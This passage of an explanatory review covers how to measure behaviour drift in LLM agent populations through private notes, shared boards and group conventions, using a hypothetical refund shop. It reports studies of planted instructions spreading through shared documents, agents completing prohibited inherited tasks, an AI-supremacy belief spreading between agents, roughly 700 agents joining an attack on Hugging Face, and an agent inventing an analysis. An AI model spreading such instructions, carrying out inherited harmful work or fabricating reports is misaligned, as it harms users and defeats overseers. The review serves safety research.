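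The manager therefore replays some claims, first giving the model exactly the logged context several times. If the agent skips lookups much more or less often than before, the log is missing something. Then, much as in the DriftGuard experiments, the manager removes or replaces one retrieved note and keeps everything else the same. This measures the note's effect on those claims, regardless of why the software selected it.

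After that, the manager can vary the notebook and the retrieval rule separately. Suppose that over three months the agent added many notes, and a software update also changed the search from returning one note to returning five. The manager runs the same test claims through all four combinations and records how often the agent does the required lookup:

| | Search returns one note | Search returns five notes |
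|---|---|---|
| First-week notebook | 98% | 98% |
| Three-month notebook | 94% | 55% |

Comparing the first week with the present shows only a fall from 98 to 55 per cent. The full table shows that the new notes did little harm when the search returned a single note, and that the new search did no harm when the notebook was clean. The notebook contained a bad note, but the old search seldom selected it. Restoring either the old notebook or the old search would bring back most of the lookups, although under the old search the bad note could still be retrieved for a claim that matches it well.

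A comparison that changes two things at once can give misleading results. The planned comparison in *Externalise the Memory* (2026), which concerns task success rather than values, was between an agent that used retrieval and another that had its experience trained into its weights. The agent with retrieval did better by 23 percentage points, but the two agents also had different weights. When the weights were the same, the difference between using retrieval and not using it was 34 points.

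Many agents write their own search queries, which complicates a replay. If a new note changes the agent's first step, the agent may write a different query at the second and retrieve different text, even though nothing else in the notebook or the search method has changed. The manager can measure the note's direct effect, which is easier to trace, by reusing the logged queries. Letting the agent write new queries measures the total effect, which better predicts what will happen in the shop.

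### Notes for a later agent

Notes can also carry the effects of one agent's working conditions to an agent that never experienced them. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (2026) reports an experiment with 3,680 sessions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent summarised a technical document as one worker in a team of four. For half of the agents, the manager quickly accepted the summary and gave clear feedback. For the other half, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The experiment also varied the pay, how polite the manager was and whether poor performers faced replacement. Each agent then answered a survey on its political attitudes.

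The repeated rejections made agents more likely to question the legitimacy of the system they worked in, while pay and manners had no large effect. The shift was small on the seven-point scale, about 2 to 5 per cent, but larger relative to the usual spread of the answers, up to 0.6 standard deviations for Sonnet 4.5.

A smaller, preliminary follow-up tested whether the shift could outlast the session. Agents from both conditions wrote a note of two or three paragraphs for a future instance of themselves that would work in a different setting. New agents then received these notes and did the easy version of the job. On average, the notes from overworked agents moved the new agents' attitudes in the same direction as the repeated rejections had. Because all the new agents had the same easy work, their own conditions can't explain the difference. The notes were mostly about the work and seldom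 mentioned politics. In one, Gemini 3 Pro warned of systems that enforce rules arbitrarily.

It is less clear whether the new agents' values changed. They had read that a workplace like theirs could be arbitrary, which is some reason to doubt the system's legitimacy. One check would be to give other agents a dry factual account of the same rejections. If their answers shifted just as far, the agents were responding to information about the job; otherwise, the tone of the notes mattered. The experiment also measured only survey answers, not whether agents with such notes work differently.

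A test in the next session can't show how long such an effect lasts. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) found that a goal written to memory can persist through 100 sessions of unrelated work. For a refund agent, it would make sense to repeat the same test claims after 1, 10 and 100 sessions, always on copies of the agent that can't write to the live notebook.

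### Deleting a note leaves what the agent made from it

Suppose the manager deletes the note about returning customers, and the agent still skips lookups a week later. The note may still have caused the change, because the agent may have used it before it was deleted. The agent could have written a monthly summary that recommends quick approvals, saved a step-by-step procedure without the lookup, and stored some finished cases as examples. Any of these can lead it to keep skipping lookups.

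Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, treat the store as a graph. Each stored item is a point, and an arrow runs from u to v if the agent used u to produce v. If F is the set of items that somebody deletes or corrects, the affected set is

C(F) = everything reachable from F along the arrows, including F itself.

The summary is in C(F) because the agent wrote it from the note. A procedure that the agent later based on the summary is also in C(F), but a note that only covers the same topic is not.

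Zhao and colleagues then tested six existing memory systems, including Mem0, with three kinds of event: deleting an item, correcting it, or changing a tool it depended on. After the event, between 69.8 and 94.3 per cent of the affected items were still available to the agent, and between 92.4 and 99.7 per cent of the later actions they examined relied on information that was no longer valid. Their own method left no affected items available. It first withdraws everything in C(F), then rebuilds the items that still have valid support and makes them available again only after a check.

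That zero follows from the design, because the method withdraws every affected item and the experiment assumed that every arrow was recorded. An agent that writes a summary from 50 notes may not record which of them shaped it, and the method will miss anything beyond a missing arrow. The results are also about outdated information in general, not values, though a bad rule would spread through summaries and procedures in the same way.

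For the refund agent, the manager can run three copies on the same test claims: one with the full notebook, one without the note, and one without the note or anything the agent derived from it (the summary, the procedure and the saved examples). If the copies do the required lookup on 50, 55 and 97 per cent of the claims respectively, deleting the note alone recovers only 5 percentage points, and deleting the derived material as well recovers another 42. If the record of what came from what is incomplete, the manager can restore a version of the notebook saved before the note existed. This also removes every unrelated note written since then, so it can show that the change depends on something the agent wrote after that save, but not that this note started it.

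## How is change measured in a shared scratchpad?

A single post on the refund shop's shared board waived lookups for claims under 40 dollars and changed all ten agents at once, although nine of them had never thought of the rule. Retiring the agent that wrote the post wouldn't reverse the change, because the post would stay up. Testing the agents one at a time might miss the change if the tester gives each agent its model, instructions and notebook but doesn't connect the board. This in effect resets the board, so the agent may check every claim, as it did in the first week.

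Agents can also share text even when nobody has set up a board for them. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), simulated personal assistants had private memories and couldn't message each other, but their users exchanged reports and other documents. In the larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, an instruction planted in one document reached 60 to 80 per cent of the assistants, through chains of up to eight handovers. The researchers had optimised the instruction to spread, so this is close to a worst case. Still, a manager listing the places where refund agents share text should include customer files and ordinary folders.

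### Removing only the sharing

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with an unusually clean control. Each run, called a world, had four agents with short arithmetic tasks and a shared store that the instructions presented as each agent's own workspace. Two of the agents had halves of one problem. Each could work out the digit sum of a different number, but both had to submit the product of the two sums, so each needed the other's result. No prompt mentioned other agents.

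In the shared condition, all four agents used the same store. In the private condition, they had the same tools and instructions, but each saw only its own entries. With GPT-6 Astra, both partners submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 worlds with a shared store and in none of 50 with private ones. In a second version, which another researcher built independently, the count was 47 with a shared store and zero with private ones. The partners still wrote to their stores in every private world, so they lacked only access to each other's entries.

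The experiment measured success at arithmetic, not values, but the refund shop could use the same control. The manager would start ten agents on one shared board, give ten others each a private copy of it, and send both groups the same claims. If an agent with a private board invents the 40-dollar rule, only that agent can follow it.

The agents' instructions included a reminder to check the shared workspace again before submitting. Without it, the number of worlds in which any GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50, in both versions of the experiment. The partners had all looked at the store in their first step, when it was empty, and none listed its contents again after the other had written something. A store and an instruction can therefore interact, much as memory and instructions did in Tallam's experiment. If a software update removed a similar reminder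 from the refund agents' instructions, they might go back to checking claims even though the bad post was still on the board.

Gemini 3.7 Flash failed for a different reason. Its partners never wrote down a result in 100 worlds, so there were none to find. When Abrahamsson and colleagues put both results into the store beforehand, the partners succeeded in all 50 worlds. The model used shared text when it was available but wrote none itself. Filling a store in advance is a kind of transplant, and it tests how agents respond to a post separately from whether they would have written it.

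### Old and fresh agents, old and clean boards

A private-board control shows whether a change needs sharing in order to arise. Once a change has happened, the manager also needs to know where it is now, since agents may have copied what they read. This takes four groups: fresh agents with the old board, old agents with a clean board, old agents with the old board, and fresh agents with a clean board. A fresh agent has its first-week notebook and an empty context. A clean board has its first-week contents. Suppose the agents do the required lookup on these shares of the test claims:

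| | Clean board | Three-month board |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh agents | 98% | 50% |
| Three-month agents | 69% | 50% |

The top row shows that the board alone can produce the whole drop. The left column shows that the agents also carry part of the change, since cleaning the board brings the three-month agents back only to 69 per cent, a recovery of 19 of the 48 points.

The average of 69 per cent combines two groups, so it is worth reporting the results agent by agent. Six agents saved the 40-dollar rule in their notebooks and check half of the claims with or without the board. The other four saved nothing and go back to checking 98 per cent when the board is removed, so the average is (6 × 50 + 4 × 98)/10, or about 69. If none had saved the rule, all ten would have returned to 98 per cent, and a test without the board would not have detected the change.

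As with a transplanted notebook, the manager should add one control with unrelated posts of the same length and another with only the suspect post removed. The copies must also be unable to write to the board during the test, because the six agents that saved the rule might otherwise post it again.

After the test, the manager could let the three-month agents post again on a separate, clean board and see over a few weeks whether the rule returns. If it does, deleting the post would not have been a lasting fix. Ding and colleagues point out that a retraction must reach every derived copy in every agent that read the original, and that research on shared memory rarely measures whether this happens.

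### Logging who read what

The four groups show how much the board matters, but not which post changed which agent. To find that out, the manager needs an exposure log that records which posts entered each agent's context, which version the agent saw and when, and what the agent wrote and did afterwards.

Abrahamsson and colleagues log writing an entry, seeing it in a list and reading it as separate events. In 501 worlds, an agent's list included an entry by another agent, and in 493 of these an agent read one. Most of the difference between models came from whether agents wrote entries. In the main study, the partners wrote to the store in all 50 worlds with GPT-6 Astra but in only 9 of 50 with Claude Sonnet 5. A count of influenced agents would make Claude Sonnet 5 look resistant to other agents' text, although in most worlds it had none to read.

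A log can also make it look as if agents influenced each other when they hardly did. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5 nano read another agent's entry in 17 of 50 worlds without listing the store. In most of these worlds, two agents had picked the same name for an entry, such as "calc", and the second had overwritten the first's number, so the first agent got the wrong number when it looked up its own entry. Only 2 worlds remained after excluding reads of names that the reader had used itself. An agent can also read an entry without accepting it. In one world, an agent found the value 77 where it had stored 52, noted that 77 was wrong and submitted 52.

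The order of events in a log can rule out some explanations. If a refund agent was already skipping lookups on Monday and first read the post on Tuesday, the post didn't start the skipping. But an agent that read the post first might have skipped the lookups anyway, because it faced the same broken database as the post's author. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators matched many messages to the agents that wrote and read them, but measuring how much of the agents' behaviour came from the board, rather than from their common models, training and tasks, would require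 reruns without the board.

### Starting a change, adopting it and recovering

A test that finds almost no bad behaviour in fresh agents may be a poor guide to how they would respond to a bad post. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tencent, therefore separates three rates. Origination is how often an agent starts on an unsafe course by itself. Adoption is how often an agent follows an unsafe course it received from another agent. Recovery is how often, and how soon, an affected agent returns to safe behaviour.

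Origination can be very rare and still matter. If each session has a probability p of producing a bad post, and the sessions are independent, the probability of at least one in M sessions is

1 − (1 − p)^M.

Suppose a refund agent invents a rule for skipping lookups and posts it to the shared scratchpad in one session out of 1,000. A test of 20 sessions would have a 98 per cent chance of missing this. But if ten agents work 100 sessions each, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them posts such a rule. After that, the shop's lookup rate depends on how widely the agents adopt it.

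Wu and colleagues compared origination and adoption in 20 simulated workplace scenarios, such as approving a software release or handling a refund. Each model did a normal version of the task, received a direct request for a prohibited action, or inherited unfinished work that was already heading towards that action, with the message "Continue". A protected log recorded whether the model itself carried out the action. These are the shares of scenarios in which it did:

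| | Normal task | Direct request | Inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Harm occurred in 0 to 5 per cent of the normal tasks and in 40 to 95 per cent of those with inherited work. Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests wouldn't have predicted the last column well, since GLM-5.3-Flash refused or failed to carry out most direct requests but completed 40 per cent of the harmful tasks it inherited. For DeepSeek, nine scenarios went from harmless under a direct request to harmful with inherited work, and none went the other way. For Qwen, two scenarios became harmful and one became harmless, which could easily be chance.

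Each figure comes from one run of each scenario. Wu and colleagues calculate that a result of 0 in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent, so the first column can't show how rare origination is. The inherited work was also synthetic, and agents might respond differently to a post that another agent wrote during its normal work. No recipient passed anything on, so the experiment covers only a single handover.

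Recovery is the least well measured of the three. An agent that did no harm might have refused, finished the task safely, got stuck or run out of time. In a further test with only part of the inherited work, DeepSeek did no harm in 60 runs, but it never completed the safe alternative. It timed out in 22 and left the other 38 unresolved. Counting all 60 runs as recoveries would have given a rate of 100 per cent. In the refund shop, the manager could measure recovery better by starting with agents that are already skipping lookups, taking the post down, and recording how many sessions pass before each one checks claims normally again. The manager should count separately any agents whose notebooks somebody has cleared, because they were repaired from outside.

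### Further adopters per adopter

These rates can be combined into one number that epidemiologists use for diseases, R, the average number of further adopters that each adopter produces. In the simplest version of Wu and colleagues' model,

R = d × q.

Here d is the number of agents that an adopter passes the text to before the adopter recovers, and q is the probability that a recipient adopts the text. If a refund agent's advice reaches four others and each has a 20 per cent chance of following it, R is 0.8. When R is below 1, a chain has 1/(1 − R) adopters on average, including the first, or five in this case. If a common board doubles the audience to eight, R is 1.6, and the advice can keep spreading until few agents are left to adopt it.

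A post on a board can reach readers for as long as it stays up, even long after its author has stopped working, so it makes sense to count adopters per post as well as per agent. The timing of the count matters too. Suppose one agent posts the 40-dollar rule and the other nine adopt it directly. The author produced nine adopters and the others produced none, an average of 0.9. If each later adopter has one source, any spread that starts with one agent and has ended with n adopters, including the first, gives an average of (n − 1)/n, because everyone except the first adopted from somebody. That average is always below 1, even if the whole population changed, so the manager has to count the early adopters separately to see whether a rule was spreading fast.

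Assigning each adopter to a source can also be difficult, because an agent may have read the original post and two reposts before it changed. The exposure log doesn't show which of them influenced the agent, but replaying the session without one of them can help, as it did for notes in a private memory.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured adoption directly in *Mind Viruses*. They had six agents work on a coding project. The agents shared a folder and could message each other, and each had a private memory file. One agent started with instructions to spread a belief, which ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. After 30 turns, a judge model scored each agent's memory file from 0 to 3. Only a score of 3, which meant the file clearly advocated the belief, counted as adoption. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen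 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs generally spread more easily. When the first agent could reach only one of the others, few of the rest adopted its belief.

The memory file records what an agent says, but agents didn't always act on it. In the runs on AI supremacy, seriously harmful acts were rare even though many agents endorsed the cause in their files. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the spread happened through the shared folder, because the first agent could only send messages, while the others could use both messages and files. Repeating it with private folders, like Abrahamsson and colleagues' private stores, would separate the effect of files from that of messages.

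A second experiment gives the clearest numbers for R, although it had no common store. Agents met in pairs, and the software wiped their contexts between meetings, so an idea could last only in an agent's own files. The ideas this time included an action, such as creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency. Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded how often an agent that carried the idea passed it on to a new one:

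| Where the carrier kept the idea | Passed on | Failed because of the carrier | Failed because of the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, first carrier | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Standing instructions, later carriers | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file, later carriers | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The idea tends to spread when each carrier meets more than 1/p new agents, where p is the probability of passing it on in one meeting. This threshold is about two agents for later carriers with the idea in their standing instructions, and about six for those that kept it in another file. The second group usually failed to pass it on because they never brought it up. In the refund shop, a rule in a notebook that loads every morning would likewise return to the board sooner than one in an archive.

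These rates are again near the top of what to expect, because the researchers selected the texts for their ability to spread on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions almost completely prevented adoption. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts at this kind of spread, none of them very successful. They expect that an idea that did take hold would be hard to remove, since most of its carriers would have to be reset at once to keep it from returning.

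An idea can also change as agents pass it on. In some chains, the original belief faded while agents kept passing on some message at a steady rate. For example, a message about the dominance of the United States turned into one about the importance of the agents' own computer infrastructure. A probe for the original belief would have shown a decline, even though the number of agents passing on some version of the message hadn't fallen. The 40-dollar rule could similarly lose its link to the broken database and end up as advice not to waste time on small claims. The safest approach is to track how many agents repost some version of a rule, the content of the current version, and how often agents do the lookup.

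### Rules for what goes on the board

In the cases so far, every agent could post anything. Many organisations would want a rule for what a shared memory accepts, and that rule alone can change a population's behaviour. Cuadros and colleagues describe such rules as a form of selection: agents produce varied candidate memories, and the rule determines which ones last and influence later work. They distinguish four arrangements, in which the store keeps everything, software enforces principles that people wrote, tests or performance scores determine what is kept, or a person approves each entry.

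For example, suppose the refund agents propose 100 posts in a month and 10 of them recommend skipping a check. The software keeps the 25 posts that most shortened claim handling, including all 10 that recommend skipping a check. Those 10 now make up 40 per cent of the board, compared with 10 per cent of the proposals. The agents are no more inclined to write such posts than before, but they all now read a board weighted towards speed. A manager who saved only the accepted posts couldn't tell whether the board changed because of the selection or because the agents were writing different posts. Cuadros and colleagues recommend keeping rejected entries on record because they show how the selection worked.

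Cuadros and colleagues' evidence comes from one running system, whose operator approves what enters the common memory. The system had 12 records of events, 10 approved and 2 proposed, and 8 approved principles. The records include a version of the system's registry that failed review and a revised one that passed. They also show that, after the approval process was in place, an agent invented an analysis of a source it hadn't read, which led to a new principle about abstaining in such cases. The process can therefore work as described and leave a usable trail. As Cuadros and colleagues acknowledge, they did not compare the system with a similar one under another rule, so it is unknown whether human approval made the agents behave any differently. Researchers could test this by putting the same candidate posts through each of the four arrangements and giving the resulting boards to identical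 fresh agents.

### How many observations is a population?

Suppose 100 refund agents read one board and 50 of them skip lookups. The agents read the same posts and may have copied each other, so their behaviour is correlated. Treating them as 100 independent observations would give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is too small. If the whole shop were run many times from the same start, each time with a new board, the within-group correlation, ρ, would be the share of the total variation between agents that comes from differences between runs. When ρ is 0, agents on the same board are no more alike than agents on different boards, and when ρ is 1, all agents on the same board do the same thing.

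*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies a standard correction, which the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965, to teams of agents. With N agents, the effective number of independent observations is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.5, N_eff is 100/(1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 2. Even with 1,000 agents on the same board, N_eff would be about 2, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

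Education researchers have the same problem when they test a teaching method on whole classes. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a guide to such trials, explains that the number of classes usually matters more than the number of students in each. The same is true of boards. With ρ at 0.5, dividing the same 100 agents among ten boards of ten gives 10 × 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 18 effective observations.

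The correlation may be much lower than 0.5 in practice. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) estimated it for groups of eight copies of one model that answered a personality questionnaire before and after discussing a budget. The estimates ranged from −0.079 to 0.129. At the top of that range, treating the eight agents as independent would overstate the sample size by a factor of 1.91, so they are equivalent to about four independent agents. A group of 100 with the same correlation would be equivalent to about seven. But those agents talked in pairs and had no common board, and a clear rule that every agent reads could make their behaviour much more alike. The correlation can also depend on group size, so a value from ten agents may not hold for 100. It can't be estimated from a single board, because there is no other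 board to compare with.

The manager can still test hundreds of fresh copies on one saved board. If the copies can't write to it or to each other, they give a precise estimate of what that board does to a fresh agent. To learn whether shops like this one tend to drift, the manager has to rerun the board and its readers together from the same starting point, and compare one average per run. Abrahamsson and colleagues did this on a small scale, with 50 separate worlds in each condition. Suppose the refund shop is run ten times, for three months each. The lookup rate stays at 98 per cent in seven runs and falls to 50 per cent in the other three, where somebody happened to post the 40-dollar rule. A single run would have shown either no change or a very large one, however many agents were reading the board.

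## How can a population's values shift while its members stay the same?

Suppose the refund shop takes down its common board, and no agent joins or leaves. For some claims, the shop's policy lets an agent either pay at once or check the courier's records first. Two agents picked at random decide each of these claims separately. The claim goes through if they make the same choice; otherwise it comes back and both agents lose time. Each agent records both choices in its own notebook. In the first week, the agents pay at once about half the time. A month later, all ten do so almost every time, although nobody has written a rule or given any advice.

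The change is stored in ten private notebooks that now match. If the manager clears one agent's notebook, that agent goes back to paying at once half the time, but its partners still pay at once, so it soon does the same. The other nine hardly change. A manager who cleared the notebooks one at a time, letting each agent return to work before clearing the next, might conclude that none of them mattered. Clearing all ten together would undo the change, at least for a while.

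### How a group settles on a convention

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this kind of change with a naming game, in which each agent tries to pick the same name as its partner. Most of their groups had 24 copies of one model. Each interaction went as follows:

1. The software picked two agents at random.
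2. It gave each agent the rules, a list of permitted letters in random order, and a record of that agent's last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points.
3. Each agent picked a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched, and both lost 50 if they didn't.
4. The software added the result to both records and dropped anything older than five interactions.

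The prompt described a game between two players. It never mentioned a group, and no points depended on what the whole group did.

Early pairs seldom matched because agents had ten letters to choose from. But agents tended to repeat a letter that had just matched and to switch to their partner's letter after a mismatch, so common letters became more common. With three of the four models, the group settled on one letter by about the 15th round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

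Based on the measured choice probabilities, a reset agent would usually rejoin its group by its second meeting. In a version with only the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty record picked M 50.8 per cent of the time. After one meeting in a group that has agreed on M, the agent picks M 99.0 per cent of the time if it picked M in that meeting, and 95.1 per cent if it picked Q. Its overall probability of picking M in the second meeting is therefore 0.508 × 0.990 + 0.492 × 0.951, or about 97 per cent.

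Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents developed a convention. They showed 14 models the rules and asked what the game reminded them of. Most identified a coordination game in which repeating a successful choice is rewarded, and many predicted that the players would converge. The agents might therefore be reproducing published results from their training data. Flint Ashery and colleagues replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that every model they asked answered as if it were playing against one partner. In a group, an agent that kept using its first successful letter would hinder agreement, because different pairs start with different letters.

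The dispute matters more for explaining why agents cooperate than for locating a change. Any knowledge from training was already in the frozen weights in the first round. That knowledge may help explain why agents converge, but it can't explain why a group that was evenly split between Q and M now uses only M.

### Members alone and members together

Flint Ashery and colleagues also asked whether the winning letter was simply the one that agents preferred from the start. They let agents with empty records choose between Q and M, 5,000 times for Llama 3 and 10,000 times for each of the other models. Then they ran 40 groups of each model:

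| | Agents with no record that picked M | Groups that agreed on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the percentages in the first column differs significantly from 50, yet groups of Llama agents nearly always chose M. The result for Claude is much weaker, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time. The result also depends on the letters. When Llama 3 groups chose between F and J instead of Q and M, 24 of 40 chose F, which could easily be chance.

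A small individual preference that the first test missed can't explain the result for Llama 3, whose agents leaned slightly towards Q, if at all. Flint Ashery and colleagues found a better explanation in how Llama 3.1 responds to short histories. After one interaction, it treated the two letters almost alike, but after two mismatches it favoured M. An agent that had picked Q against M, and then M against Q, chose M next 55 per cent of the time. If the letters in that history were swapped, an even-handed agent would choose Q 55 per cent of the time, but Llama 3.1 chose it only 15 per cent of the time. By the third interaction, agents picked M 56 per cent of the time overall. Their partners then met M more often, which gave M a further advantage.

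The agents were therefore unbiased only when their records were empty. On the fixed-function view, the model was always disposed to prefer M given certain histories, but a solitary agent never accumulates those histories. Repeatedly testing one agent with an empty record would miss this preference, while testing it with many different records could find it.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

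Once a group had agreed, Flint Ashery and colleagues made some of its members pick the other letter every time, whatever happened. They increased the number of these committed agents until the whole group switched:

| | To overturn agreement on M | To overturn agreement on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
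| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups switched from Q to M on their own. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. Here it ranges from zero to two thirds, depending on the model and the convention, so a threshold measured in one case is weak evidence about another. The figures for Llama 3 are rough, because they come from three runs each and from agents that remembered only three interactions.

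Introducing committed agents changes who is in the group, but the other members switch even though nobody has edited their records or instructions. In the refund shop, the same test would show how firmly the agents stick to paying refunds immediately. If two agents that always check first can get the other eight to do the same, the manager has an easy fix, but if it takes seven, clearing every notebook would be easier.

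### Why larger groups are more predictable

In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words, many of them socially loaded, such as "straight" and "gay". Running thousands of live agents would have cost too much, so they first measured how each of four models responds to every possible record of past interactions. Two agents each choose one of two words, so an interaction has four possible results, and a memory of up to five interactions can hold 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different records. The simulated agents then chose words according to the measured probabilities. When compared with live agents, the simulations gave very similar results.

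Interaction sometimes strengthened an existing preference and sometimes created one where agents had none. It could also reverse one: Llama 3.1 agents with no record preferred "straight", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", individual agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies, yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

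The number of agents affected how predictable the outcome was. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 60 per cent of groups of 3 settled on "African", as did 72 per cent of groups of 10, 98 per cent of groups of 100 and, after rounding, 100 per cent of groups of 1,000. For every combination of model and word pair that reached agreement, the same word always won above a certain group size, which ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000. Large groups of Llama agents sometimes failed to agree when choosing between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more".

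In a small group, a few lucky matches at the start can decide the outcome. In a very large one, chance differences between agents nearly cancel out, so the group can be described by an equation with no random term:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents whose record is k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with record i has record k after meeting an agent with record j. Two groups that start with the same shares must end with the same shares. For some pairs of words, agreement is stable on only one of the two. For others, agreement on either word would last once reached, but a group that starts with empty records always settles on the same one.

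### When agreement is a lottery

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, starts from the opposite case, in which agents have no preference of any kind, and shows that they can still come to agree. In this model, each agent has a probability for every label. A speaker picks one label at random according to its probabilities, and the listener moves part of the way towards it:

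new probabilities = (1 − α) × old probabilities + α × label heard

The label heard counts as a probability of 1 for that label and 0 for the rest. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly one message changes the listener. An evenly balanced group would stay balanced if agents could exchange their full probabilities, but each agent has to say a single label. The listener treats that random choice as evidence and becomes more likely to say the same label to others. Tanaka calls the result memetic drift, after genetic drift, in which a useless mutation can spread through a small population by chance.

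Now suppose that agents lean slightly towards one of two labels. If h measures that lean and N is the number of agents, the probability that the favoured label wins is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−Nh/α)).

For example, let h be 0.01, which means that an evenly balanced refund agent says "pay at once" 50.25 per cent of the time, and let α be 0.2. With this same slight lean, paying at once wins in 62 per cent of runs in a shop with 10 agents and in more than 99 per cent in a shop with 100. The lean would be very hard to detect by testing agents individually, since it takes about 150,000 trials to bring the usual margin of error down to 0.25 percentage points, the size of the lean.

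Tanaka found this pattern with GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied from run to run with 8 agents but was consistently "Cat" with 800. In further experiments, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents came to agree on meaningless labels without any reward for matching. The number of interactions they needed grew roughly with the square of the group's size, as the model predicts, although these groups had at most 32 agents and each size had only five runs. Agreement alone is therefore poor evidence that agents reasoned their way to an answer or share a preference.

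### Are these values?

A letter of the alphabet isn't a value, and Flint and colleagues describe the bias they measure as a gap between individual and group preferences, not a conflict with human values. Paying before checking would count as a value in the sense used here, but the shop example is made up. The case for treating these results as evidence about values depends on experiments with opinions and moral judgements.

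*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing positions, most of them political or moral. Most experiments had 50 agents. The software repeatedly picked one agent, showed it which position each of the others supported, and asked which it wanted to support. Agents got no reward for agreeing and had no memory, even of their own last answer.

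For nearly all models and positions, the probability of choosing the first position followed one formula:

P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here m is the share of agents that support the first position minus the share that support the second, β is how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is the model's own lean. Suppose the first position is that agents should check before paying, with β = 2 and h = 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent supports checking 60 per cent of the time. But a large group can stay at either 99 per cent support for checking or only 3.5 per cent. An agent added to the second group would see that nearly everyone opposes checking, so it would support checking only 3.5 per cent of the time. To tip the group back, the manager would have to raise support for checking above about 40 per cent.

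Real models behaved this way on many topics. When Gemma 3 27B agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved to the first. When 90 per cent started with the second, nearly every group stayed with it. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", they ended up with renewable energy wherever they started. Either option could last in more than 60 per cent of the pairs for Gemma, about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues could also switch a group of 50 from one option to the other by adding 35 agents that never changed their answer. The group kept its new position after they removed those agents.

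These agents have no notebooks, so the change is in the positions that the other agents currently hold. Testing any member alone would show no change. De Marzo and colleagues call such a group misaligned, meaning only that it holds the opposite of what the same agents choose when they start evenly split. The agents answered with just a label, saw no arguments and had little or no chance to reason first, so agents that have to justify a decision about somebody's money may conform less.

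Discussion can also change moral judgements. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups made up of copies of one model exchanged views for six rounds, and were then more likely than the same model alone to approve of breaking moral norms for a greater benefit. The size and causes of the shift varied between models. The features of an argument that predict a similar shift in people mostly didn't predict it in the models.

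It's less clear how much of such a shift requires other agents. Zheng and colleagues gave clones a personality questionnaire before and after they discussed a budget. Clones in a comparison group wrote privately instead, each as many times as the others did in conversation. The clones that talked for 30 rounds changed their answers by 0.92 points more, summed over five traits, than clones that had only read their briefing. Those that wrote alone changed by about 0.7 points more than the briefing-only clones, so about three quarters of the apparent social influence also appeared without any conversation. In both scenarios, the remaining difference of about 0.2 points between talking and writing alone could be due to chance.

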